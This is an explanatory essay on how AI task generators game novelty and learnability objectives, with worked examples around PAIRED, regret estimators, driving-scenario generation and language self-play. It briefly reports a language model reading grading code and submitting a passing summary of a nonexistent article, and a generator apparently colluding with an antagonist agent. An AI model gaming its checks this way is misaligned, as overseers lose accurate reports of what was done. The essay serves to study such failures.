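# How Task Generators Game Their Novelty and Learnability Objectives

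## Task generators and the objectives they are trained on

A task generator is a model or search process that writes training tasks for another AI system, the solver. Researchers build generators because AI models now learn a great deal from practice on automatically graded tasks, and people cannot write such tasks quickly or cheaply enough. To give a generator an objective, its designers pick something they can measure for every task, such as how often the solver fails, and reward or select the generator for tasks that score well. But the solver learns nothing from some high-scoring tasks. If these tasks dominate the curriculum (the changing stream of tasks on which the solver trains), the result is a degenerate curriculum, in which the generator scores well while the solver learns little or nothing.

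### Tasks, checkers and practice

A task has a starting situation, a goal and a checker, which is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, divides the starting situation into a "world" and the tools for acting on it. In a software task, the world might be a code repository as it stood on a certain day, including the bug. The tools are a command line and a compiler, the goal comes from the bug report, and the checker runs the project's tests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe office tasks with the same parts: a cloned spreadsheet program, an instruction to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and a script that compares the result with a reference solution.

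Reinforcement learning trains the solver on tasks like these. The solver attempts a task several times, the checker marks each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the solver's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average mark from each attempt's mark and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the differences are zero, so the marks provide no signal for adjusting the weights.

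In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the chance that a group of G attempts at a task all get the same mark: p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the solver's true success probability. With eight attempts, this chance is under 1% when p is one half, about 10% when p is a quarter, and about 92% when p is one in a hundred. So a task is useful for practice only while the solver sometimes passes it and sometimes fails.

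A task therefore stops being useful for training once the solver gets good enough at it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the solver passes it about 70% of the time. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) wrote that agents in simulators likewise stop learning once they have mastered the environments they were given.

Replacing worn-out tasks by hand is slow. Hall describes how researchers built SWE-bench, a well-known set of software tasks, from real code changes on GitHub. They started with just over 90,000 changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had both a usable statement of the goal and a test to check it, and only 2,294 of those remained after the researchers tried to rebuild the software and run the tests. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks by hand. The developers flagged more than two thirds for removal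 and OpenAI kept 500, but a later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were still broken. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a commissioned task at $200 to $2,000.

### One round of the loop

The alternative is to have a model write the tasks. Liu and colleagues' system shows one round of the resulting loop, here in a simulated household:

1. The generator explores the house and proposes a task, such as moving a certain mug to a certain desk. It then carries out the task itself, and the system saves the state in which the house ends up. That saved state serves as the checker: a later attempt passes if it ends in a matching state.
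2. A filter removes proposals that are malformed, that contain redundant subtasks, or that name objects the generator never came across. Any check that a task must pass before training uses it is a validity gate.
3. The house returns to its starting state and the solver makes k attempts, without seeing how the generator did it.
4. The system computes the solve rate s, the share of attempts that pass. Three passes out of eight give s = 0.375. This is an estimate of the true probability p, and a rough one: with eight attempts its standard error can be as large as 0.18.
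5. Both models learn. The solver's update makes its successful attempts more likely, while the generator's update makes high-scoring tasks more likely.

Liu and colleagues run the last step in alternating phases, freezing one model while the other trains. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead uses a single language model for both roles in its coding experiments, following the earlier system Absolute Zero. Self-play usually means training in which the generator and solver improve against each other, whether they are one model or two. Papers also call the generator a proposer, challenger, conjecturer, teacher or adversary.

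Training a generator is attractive because the curriculum can keep up with the solver. As the solver improves, s rises on the old kinds of task, their score changes, and the generator's updates move it toward other kinds without anyone having to write new tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, Liu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent reached 59.67% task success after training only on generated tasks. The same kind of training on human-written tasks gave 62.65%, but people had needed five months to create AppWorld's data.

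### What designers want, and what they measure

Designers of task generators want tasks that make the solver better at something they care about, such as fixing other software bugs, proving other theorems or handling real users' requests. A particular solve rate is not their end goal. *CompassPlay* defines a task's value as the drop in the solver's error, after one small training step on that task, on a set of reference problems that represent the target skills.

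SOAR, an earlier system, targets this quantity fairly directly by training a copy of the solver on some generated tasks and testing the copy. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, built for comparison, each step of generator training required 16 training runs of solver copies. Those runs produced only two to four distinct scores to share among 256 tasks, so all that computation gave very little guidance about any one task.

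Most designers therefore use a proxy, commonly some function of the solve rate. The solver has to attempt the tasks anyway to learn, so measuring the solve rate often takes little extra computation. However, two tasks with equal solve rates can exercise quite different skills, and a checker that correctly marks every attempt does not show whether practice on the task is useful.

Sometimes even measuring the solve rate takes too much compute. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Even in a coding domain where attempts need much less compute, 30 steps of generator training took 53,664 solver attempts. They instead train the generator using a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a frozen model's internal activations whether a task's solve rate falls in the target range. The training signal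 is then a prediction of the solve rate, which is itself a substitute for usefulness. A bad task can score well because the probe misjudges its difficulty, or because its difficulty is right but the task is worthless.

### Specification gaming, and the same thing one level up

When an agent exploits a gap like this, AI researchers call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under some evaluation function.

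Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give a simple example. They asked language models to complete a batch of small jobs, each described in its own file, but left one file empty that should have contained an article to summarize. The models had access to the grading code, which checked only that every job had an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the grading code, and submitted a passing summary of an article that did not exist.

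In that example, the agent is a solver and the faulty specification is a checker. A task generator outputs a task instead of an answer, and its objective scores that task by failure rate, solve rate, novelty or whatever else the designers chose. A generated task can hit a target solve rate without teaching anything, just as an invented summary can pass a format check without summarizing anything. Both can score well without serving their purpose, though whether "gaming" is the right word for a generator is a separate question.

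A solver that exploits its checker produces a bad answer to one task, whereas a generator that exploits its objective produces bad practice tasks, and the solver may learn nothing from them even if it attempts every one without exploiting the checker. The two faults can also reinforce each other. If a task is impossible as stated but a trick can fool its checker, a solver that sometimes finds the trick raises the measured solve rate from zero to an intermediate value. An objective that favors intermediate solve rates will then reward the generator for that task.

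### Three ways an objective acts on a generator

Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong objective, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. So it matters how strongly a method optimizes the objective, and the three methods that designers of task generators use differ in this.

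Reinforcement learning on the generator's weights is the most direct method. Each update makes high-scoring kinds of task more probable, so the next batch contains more of them. Over many updates, tasks that exploit a loophole can go from rare accidents to most of the generator's output.

Wolf and colleagues found something close to this when they trained a generator of coding puzzles to produce tasks with solve rates in a target band. The share of its tasks in the band rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. They confirmed the increase with real solver attempts, so the generator had not merely exploited errors in the probe. But about 74% of its tasks after training were on a single topic, sorting and ordering, compared with about 32% for the most common topic before training. The reward scored each task separately, so it did not penalize repeating a topic.

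The same researchers also varied the strength of the KL term, a penalty that training of this kind usually includes for drifting away from the original model. When they weakened the penalty, more of the tasks landed in the target band, but the tasks became less varied. At the weakest setting on mathematics, the run collapsed completely. Training doesn't always narrow the range of tasks, though. In one of their mathematics settings, the most common topic took a smaller share after training than before.

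Evolutionary or archive search doesn't train the generator. Jiang's thesis describes ACCEL, which keeps an archive of game levels such as mazes. ACCEL starts with simple levels, scores them by estimated regret (the best return achievable on a level minus the solver's return), and stores the high scorers. The solver practices on the stored levels. ACCEL then makes small edits to those levels and keeps the edited versions that also score high. Over many rounds, the mazes and terrains become complex without anyone designing them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods, including POET, which evolves environments together with the agents that learn in them, and OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model writes new environments as code.

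Here the pressure comes from selection, so the edits don't need to be clever. A level that scores highly for a bad reason stays in the archive and becomes the parent of similar levels, so its flaw can spread to its descendants until a fresh evaluation lowers the level's score.

The third method is to prompt a fixed model for tasks and filter the results. Self-Instruct, an early example in Yang and colleagues' survey, has a language model write instructions with sample inputs and outputs, then removes near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues note that several systems for generating agent tasks also use fixed, prompted models. Bad tasks can pass the filter, but the model is fixed, so it does not learn to write more of them.

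Suppose that one in ten of the tasks a model writes is good and passes the filter, and one in a thousand is worthless but also passes. About 1% of the accepted tasks are then worthless, however many tasks the model writes. Now suppose the same model is trained by reinforcement learning, with the filter's score as its reward. The worthless share can then grow with every update if worthless tasks score even slightly higher than good ones, or are easier to produce reliably.

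This ranking follows from how the methods work, and it has exceptions. A filter that keeps only the best one in a million candidates may apply more optimization pressure than a short reinforcement learning run. Designers who rewrite their prompt whenever too few tasks pass are doing some optimization by hand. Some systems also mix the methods. OMNI-EPIC, for example, filters newly written environments for learnability and interest. Wolf and colleagues' test supports the claim that more pressure on a given objective can do more damage, but it doesn't rank the three methods because it varied the pressure only within reinforcement learning.

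### Five specimen tasks

Scoring the same tasks under each objective makes the objectives easier to compare. The five tasks below are made up, and some are plainly worthless. Their solve rates are true probabilities, free of sampling error.

- Task A is a maze whose goal is walled in on every side. No solver can reach it, so every attempt fails.
- Task B comes with a test that passes at random half the time, whatever the solver submits. Its solve rate is one half now and will still be one half after any amount of training.
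- Task C is a multiplication. The generator has lengthened the two numbers, digit by digit, until the solver gets the product right a quarter of the time. The question is well posed and the checker is accurate, but the extra digits add only more of the same work.
- Task D is a copy of an earlier task with the names changed. The solver passes it half the time.
- Task E is a program to repair, and the solver succeeds a quarter of the time. Fixing it takes a method of tracing errors that also works in other programs, so practice here improves the solver elsewhere.

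Only E is the kind of task designers want. The solve rates are deliberately matched, at one half for B and D and one quarter for C and E.

The bad tasks are plausible too. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task nobody ever passes might be infeasible, and that ruling this out requires having a person solve it blind. That brings back the human labor that generators are supposed to save. *CompassPlay* describes a close counterpart to Task D. In one theorem-proving run, the generator was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward depended on how closely training on the new theorem would resemble training on the old one. At the audited checkpoint, 77.5% of the generator's eligible theorems were the old theorem with the names changed.

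## Rewarding the solver's failure, and regret as the repair

The most direct objective for a task generator is the solver's failure. The generator receives −U, where U is the solver's return, or total reward, on the task. On pass/fail tasks, the equivalent is 1 − p, the chance that an attempt fails. Researchers call this minimax training because the generator minimizes the same quantity that the solver maximizes. It is worth trying because a search for failures can find weaknesses that random tasks would almost never expose.

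Task A, the maze with the walled-in goal, has a solve rate of 0, so it gets the highest possible score under this objective, 1. That score never falls, because the solver can never reach the goal. Task E, the useful program repair, starts at 0.75, but its score drops as the solver learns from it. Over a long run, the objective therefore pushes the generator away from useful tasks and toward impossible ones. Training also stalls, because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of attempts, and there are none when every attempt fails.

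### Measuring failure against what was possible

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed rewarding the generator with regret instead, taking the best achievable return over all possible policies (ways of choosing actions):

regret = max U(any policy) − U(solver)

On Task A, no policy can reach the goal, so the best achievable return is 0. The solver also gets 0, so its regret is 0. Regret can't be negative, because the maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the solver's own. An impossible task, which had the highest score under the failure objective, therefore has the lowest under regret.

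The table applies both objectives to the five specimen tasks, with a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0.

| Task | Solve rate p | Failure score 1 − p | Best possible solve rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walled-in maze | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: random test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: longer multiplication | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D: renamed copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E: useful repair | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

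Regret ranks Tasks A and B lowest if the designers can measure it exactly. It does not separate Task C from Task E, because perfect multiplication is possible and the solver falls as far short of it as it does of perfect debugging. Regret measures how much the solver can improve on a task, but not whether the improvement would help elsewhere.

If faster solutions receive higher rewards, regret should also steer the generator toward easier tasks while the solver is weak. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, for example, an agent that reaches the goal on step M, out of at most T steps, receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and an agent that never reaches it receives 0. With pass-or-fail rewards, every solvable task that the solver always fails has a regret of 1, however hard it is, so regret doesn't favor the easier ones.

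Suppose T = 250 and the solver fails two mazes, one with a shortest path of 10 steps and one with a shortest path of 100. The best possible returns are 0.964 and 0.64, and these are also the regrets because the solver's return is 0 on both. The generator therefore scores higher with the short maze. Once the solver can reach that maze's goal in 20 steps, its return there is 0.928 and the regret falls to 0.036, so the 100-step maze becomes the better choice. An impossible maze has a regret of 0 throughout. The failure objective would have scored all three mazes equally at the start, and by the end only the impossible maze would still have the top score.

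### PAIRED and its guarantees

For most tasks nobody can compute the best achievable return, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. Their system, PAIRED (short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), has three agents:

- The generator, which they call the adversary, builds a task and earns the estimated regret.
- The solver, or protagonist, attempts the task.
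- The antagonist, a second agent with the same kind of network as the solver, attempts the same task. It is on the generator's side: its successes raise the generator's reward.

The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the solver's average return. If the generator builds an impossible maze, both agents get 0 and so does the generator. To get a positive reward, it has to find tasks on which the antagonist does better than the solver.

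Two theorems support the design. One concerns minimax-regret policies, meaning those whose largest regret over all the tasks the generator could build is as small as possible. It shows that such a policy succeeds on every solvable task, meaning every task where success is possible, under two assumptions. The first is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, so that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class. The second is that some single policy succeeds on every solvable task.

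The proof starts with a policy that succeeds on every solvable task. Its regret is at most the spread among successes on a solvable task, and at most the spread among failures on an unsolvable one. Both spreads are smaller than the gap, so its regret always is too. A policy that fails a solvable task has regret at least as large as the gap on that task, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

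Training against the worst case has no such guarantee, as an example from the same paper shows. The example has two tasks, the second of which is impossible. One policy scores 0 on both, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The policy that never succeeds is better by worst-case score (0 against −1) but far worse by largest regret (100 against 1).

The other theorem connects the rule to the three agents. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its own behavior alone, and the generator and antagonist also could not do better by changing together. Then the solver has a minimax-regret policy. The generator and antagonist can be treated as one player whose interests are exactly opposed to the solver's, so the standard theorem about such two-player games applies.

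These are strong assumptions. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge. If the generator and antagonist do not coordinate, the proof shows only that, at an equilibrium, the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which means little if the antagonist performs poorly. The maze reward also breaks the assumption about successes and failures, because successes earn from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the worst success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. Both theorems describe the solver's final policy, so they do not show that the tasks used during training were good practice.

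Coordination can also go wrong, because the generator is rewarded when the antagonist succeeds and so can gain by helping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an episode from PAIRED's development in which the generator seemed to tell the two agents apart, pushing harder on the solver and making the task easier for the antagonist. In the published robot experiments, both agents received the same forces, so the generator could not favor the antagonist in this way.

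### The maze experiments

The mazes were grids with 13 × 13 free squares inside a border wall. The generator placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time. The agents saw only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and had to explore.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with three alternatives. The first was a purely adversarial generator, with no antagonist and a reward equal to minus the solver's average return. The second, a rough stand-in for POET, drew its generator and solver from populations of three each. The third placed the agent, goal and blocks at random. They tuned the shared settings equally for all the methods.

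They tracked the complexity of the mazes by the number of blocks, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest path, which they counted as zero when no path existed. The average path length therefore falls if a generator builds more impossible mazes, or if it builds easier ones. They tracked the solver by the shortest-path length of the mazes it completed. Each curve averaged five training runs.

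The random mazes did not get harder over time. Solvers that trained against the adversarial generators, single or in populations, completed paths about as long as solvers that trained on random mazes. PAIRED's mazes started with few blocks and short paths and became more complex, and its solvers completed longer paths than any of the others.

The researchers then tested the solvers on mazes they had never seen. All methods coped with two simple layouts that changed only the number of blocks, though the purely adversarial method did significantly worse on the 50-block layout. The differences were larger on three harder layouts designed by a person. On Labyrinth, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 40% of trials, against 10% for the purely adversarial method and 0% for random mazes. On Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

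Each figure comes from ten trials for each of five trained solvers, so 18% is nine successes out of 50. Trials by the same solver are also not independent tests of the training method. The ranking fits the theory, but there is little evidence for the size of the advantage. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), PAIRED performed very similarly to random generation on standard mazes of this kind, which makes the advantage look even less secure.

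The failure objective's flaw showed most clearly with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, where the generator applied extra twisting forces to the joints. Dennis and colleagues first capped these forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the purely adversarial generator could make hopping impossible, and it drove the solver's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator had the same strength available but kept the task feasible. PAIRED's solvers also coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

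Regret failed in one variant, where the generator went through the grid square by square, choosing at each whether to place a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. Solvers trained with it completed paths of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 under the usual method. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes. Every such maze has zero regret, so the generator gets no information about how to improve. Regret removes the reward for impossible tasks, but a generator that starts out making almost nothing else may never learn to make solvable ones.

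### When the second agent stops improving

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to websites. The generator chose the number of pages in a site and filled them with ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. Of the 40 parts, 26 each added a field that the solver had to fill in correctly, such as a departure date, and the other 14 served mostly as distractions. The generator could also skip a turn and add nothing.

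The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. One reason, according to Gur and colleagues, is that the solver and the antagonist earned very similar rewards early in training, so the estimated regret was tiny and gave the generator little guidance. They also explain that if the antagonist later stops improving, the generator can no longer help the solver improve once the solver catches up. The estimated regret measures only how far the solver trails the antagonist, so it is then close to zero on every task, even if both agents are still far from the best possible return.

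A maze domain in *Improving Regret Approximation* shows the same limit. Some of its mazes can be solved only by picking up a key. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the solver, so if neither has encountered a key, both fail the mazes that require one. The estimated regret of those mazes is then low, so the generator is unlikely to produce them. The solvers did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

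Gur and colleagues' fix, Flexible PAIRED, has no permanent antagonist. Two agents attempt each website, and whichever does better serves as the antagonist for that site. The generator earns the higher return minus the average of the two:

max(R₁, R₂) − ½(R₁ + R₂)

This equals half the absolute difference between the two returns, so it can't be negative, and the weaker agent always has a stronger one to catch up with. On websites it did considerably better than the original. But Dennis and colleagues had tried the same formula in their mazes and found that it did worse than a fixed antagonist. They suspected that swapping the roles kept the generator and antagonist from coordinating, which their theorem assumes they do. Which version is better may depend on whether a stuck antagonist or a lack of coordination is the bigger problem in a given domain.

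Even the flexible version gives little guidance when both agents are failing. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site with many things to click and only one correct button. Both agents collect similar small penalties, so their returns barely differ. To address this, they added a budget term that pushes the generator to add fewer parts while the better agent's return is low and more once it is positive.

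With both changes, agents succeeded more than 80% of the time at the easiest of four difficulty levels on test sites they had not seen in training, such as login forms and flight bookings. The budget term also helped the original PAIRED, but it is a separate incentive from regret. Once the agents start to succeed, it rewards the generator directly for larger sites, whether or not the additions teach the agents anything.

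### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Near-collisions are rare in recorded traffic, so researchers generate dangerous scenes in simulation to test and train driving software. The generator is usually rewarded for causing a collision, which is another form of rewarding the solver's failure. It can meet this objective with a crash that no driver could have avoided, the equivalent of the walled-in maze.

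*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a system that starts from eight-second recordings of real traffic. It adjusts the paths of the other vehicles to make one of them hit the car under test, while a learned model of traffic keeps the movements plausible. This can produce a scene in which several vehicles squeeze the car from all sides. STRIVE therefore runs a second search, which holds the other vehicles to their paths and looks for a path that would have kept the car safe. If it finds none, it discards the scene.

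Against a simple rule-based driver, the first search raised the share of scenes with a collision from 1.2% to 27.4%, and the second search found a safe path in 86.8% of those collisions. Against a car that replayed its recorded route, 43.7% of scenes had a collision, and the second search found a safe path in 82.4% of them. So 13% to 18% of the crashes were worthless by this test, even with a traffic model restraining the generator. Crashes from behind were most often unsolvable.

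More pressure toward collisions makes the problem worse. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-stage test modeled on STRIVE's. The test first measured how often a generated scene causes a collision with a car that follows its recorded route, then how often an automated driver in that car came through safely. SaFeR's generator chooses the attacking vehicle's next movement from the 20 most likely ones, and brings that vehicle closer to the car only while a separate network estimates that the car could still escape. Removing this constraint raised the collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7%, but cut the share of scenes that the automated driver survived from 86.5% to 52.7%. A competing generator, ADV-BMT, had the highest collision rate of all, at 91.5%, and the smallest share of survivable scenes, at 32.4%.

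A better driver might have handled some of the scenes where this one failed, so the figures probably overstate how many were impossible, but the trade-off is still clear.

These studies measure the scenes, but in *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) also measured how training on them affects the driver. They argue that in an unavoidable crash, the driver receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it learns only to be overcautious. They tested each scene with an expert program that knows where every other vehicle is about to go, and counted the scene as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of its route. Training the generator to prefer solvable scenes reduced the number of unsolvable ones from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The scenes remained about as dangerous, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds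 both before and after.

| Training scenes | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Unconstrained generator | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Generator trained for solvability | 14.79% | 33.27% |

The unconstrained generator still helped. Only about 4% of its scenes were unsolvable, perhaps because it had to choose among 32 candidate paths from a model of ordinary traffic. Making the scenes solvable helped further, but in normal traffic the gain was 1.16 percentage points, smaller than the variation between training runs.

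In the complete system, Mei and colleagues chose training scenes with a probability proportional to 1 minus the driver's predicted chance of success. This is the same failure objective, applied to a mix of recorded scenes and ones from the generator trained for solvability. It gave the lowest crash rates of all, at 11.80% and 31.37%. Rewarding failure can be a reasonable way to find hard tasks once something else has removed most of the impossible ones.

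How well a solvability filter works depends on how it defines solvable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simple geometric test that counts a collision as avoidable if the car had at least 5 meters of room to one side, or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. At 20 meters per second, its formula gives a stopping distance of about 32 meters. The paper treats the result as weak evidence of usefulness.

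Another problem is that Mei and colleagues' expert plans with knowledge of the future, so it can start to evade an attack before any real driver would see it coming. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring an escape that begins only after a reaction delay. The method still computes that escape with knowledge of the attacker's path, so the paper adds a check with a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information.

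A solver may be unable to learn from a scene even when the crash is avoidable. Rempe and colleagues' rule-based driver could not change lanes. When they tuned its settings on generated crashes, it failed most of the head-on and from-behind scenes at every setting they tried. The scenes revealed a fault that tuning could not fix, though an engineer could fix it by adding lane changes.

### Language Self-Play

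With language models, it can be harder to define an impossible task. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both write instructions and answer them. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored several answers to each instruction. The solver's reward was the score of its answer, and the generator's reward was the negative of the average score. This was the pure failure objective. The researchers called this version LSP-Zero, for zero-sum, because one role's gain was the other's loss.

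Here the generator does best with an instruction that no answer can satisfy, such as a meaningless string of words. Kuba and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to prevent this, but they report that in some experiments the game still eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense." In the common pattern they describe, the fault was in the solver, which learned with one particular reward model to answer most instructions in Python code, whether or not code made sense. They do not say how many runs broke down.

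Their main remedy was a second score, for quality. The original model, kept frozen, checked each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and the answer helpful. Both roles received this score on top of their usual reward, so the game was no longer zero-sum. The researchers found that they could then continue training effectively indefinitely.

The new term reduces the reward for nonsense, but it doesn't turn the objective into regret. The generator's reward is now the quality score minus the reward model's score, so it does best with instructions on which the two scorers disagree, and these need not be both hard and worth learning from. Three examples can't establish a trend, but the sample instructions in the paper suggest that some of the old pressure to make the solver fail may have remained. After 500 rounds, the generator produced a question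 about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it produced a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters on a single 12-liter scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

The effect on the solver was mixed. Kuba and colleagues measured how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original model. A model compared with itself would win about a third of the time, because ties are possible. When training started from the original model, LSP-Zero, which uses the pure failure objective, won 40.1% of comparisons, so it did produce a better model in this run. The version with the quality score won 40.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9%. When training started instead from the Alpaca-trained model, LSP-Zero lowered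 the win rate from 40.9% to 40.0%, while the version with the quality score raised it to 43.1%.

Newer systems keep the failure objective but add checks. The generator in *J-Zero* (2026) earns 1 minus the average score that a judge model gives the solver's answers, with a penalty for repetition and a check on format. Neither addition directly tests whether a task is possible. *Search Self-play* (2025) does test this. Its generator writes questions for a solver that searches for the answers, and earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. But a question counts only if the model can answer it correctly when given retrieved documents, which shows that the question is answerable.

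*SPADE* (2026) also uses a form of regret. It replaces PAIRED's antagonist with a copy of the solver that receives a short hint, and rewards the generator for how much the hint raises the return. The generator gets no reward for a task that the solver fails even with the hint, just as it gets none for the walled-in maze under PAIRED. The weak point is the hint, which the same language model writes. If the task were to guess an arbitrary number and the hint revealed it, the measured regret would be at its maximum even though the solver would have nothing to learn.

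## Where regret estimates go wrong

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so designers use an estimate of regret to reward generators and select tasks. A worthless task can score well if the estimate is wrong.

### Three estimators and a random test

PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return, which requires training the antagonist as a second agent. Two other estimates take less compute because they use only the solver's own attempts and its value function V, a network that predicts how much reward the solver will still collect from its current situation. V is commonly trained alongside the solver.

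Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the highest return the solver has ever obtained on the task, R_max, in place of the best achievable return. It subtracts the value estimate at each step t and averages over the attempt:

MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(s_t))

Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how far attempts go better than the value function predicted. The prediction error at a step is δ = reward + γ·V(next state) − V(current state), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. From each step onward, PVL adds up the errors, giving later ones less weight. It replaces negative sums with zero and averages the results:

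PVL = average over t of max(0, δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink.

Such estimates can fail on Task B, the random test. Its true regret is 0, because no policy can beat a solve rate of one half. But if the solver makes eight attempts, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1/2)^8 = 255/256, so the best return is almost always 1, while the average is about 0.5. "Best of eight minus average" is therefore about 0.5, which is entirely noise. PAIRED's estimate has the same problem if the antagonist makes eight attempts.

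Dennis and colleagues' mazes contain no randomness, so if the antagonist reaches the goal in 20 steps once, a policy that repeats its moves will always reach it in 20 steps. If a task's checker is random, one lucky pass does not show that any policy could pass reliably.

The table gives the average score of each specimen task, treated as a single-step task with an accurate value estimate. The MaxMC scores are for a solver that has passed every task except A at least once.

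| Task | True regret | Best of 8 minus average | MaxMC | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walled-in maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: random test | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C: longer multiplication | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| D: renamed copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| E: useful repair | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

All the estimates still score the impossible maze 0, but none separates B from D. PVL even scores the random test higher than the useful repair. If the solver passes with probability p, a pass beats the prediction by 1 − p and a failure counts as zero, so PVL averages p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

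Training makes this worse. As the solver masters Task E, all of E's scores fall to 0, but B's never change. B would eventually outlast every useful task in an archive of high-scoring tasks.

Using the antagonist's average return instead of its best would lower B's expected score to 0. But with eight attempts per agent, the difference between the two averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a system that keeps only the top scorers among thousands of tasks would still collect some random tests that scored well by chance. Gur and colleagues' flexible version can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out, and B would score about 0.1 on average. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns of this kind of error, in which a generator overemphasizes tasks that the agent fails through randomness.

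### What the estimates select in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that MaxMC and PVL also fail on tasks without randomness. In JaxNav, their main test domain, a simulated robot must drive to a goal across an 11-by-11-meter map, using a laser scanner to sense obstacles.

Rutherford and colleagues started with a solver trained by Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), a method that draws random levels, scores them, and replays the high scorers. ACCEL builds on PLR by also editing the stored levels. They ran the solver on random levels and selected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate from 0 to 1. They then ran it on these levels again and compared the scores with the solve rates.

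On solvable maps, regret falls as the solve rate rises. The MaxMC estimate of regret instead rose slightly with the solve rate, and it had no correlation with p(1 − p), a measure of learnability. The PVL estimate had a weak correlation with p(1 − p), but it varied so much that some maps the solver had already mastered scored as high as ones it was still learning.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the regret estimates go wrong because of the value function. The robot sees little of the map, which makes it hard for the network to predict how an attempt will go. If it predicts roughly the same value for every map, then R_max − V is high on maps where the solver has succeeded and low on maps where it hasn't, which is close to the opposite of regret.

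They also measured which levels the methods stored for training, averaging over training and over three runs. The maximum value of p(1 − p) is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean solve rate | Mean p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selected by p(1 − p) | 0.59 | 0.22 |

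So these methods were meant to find high-regret levels but mostly stored levels the solver could already solve. The random sample's average is lower partly because the sample can include impossible levels, but the stored levels have near-zero learnability regardless of how they compare with the sample.

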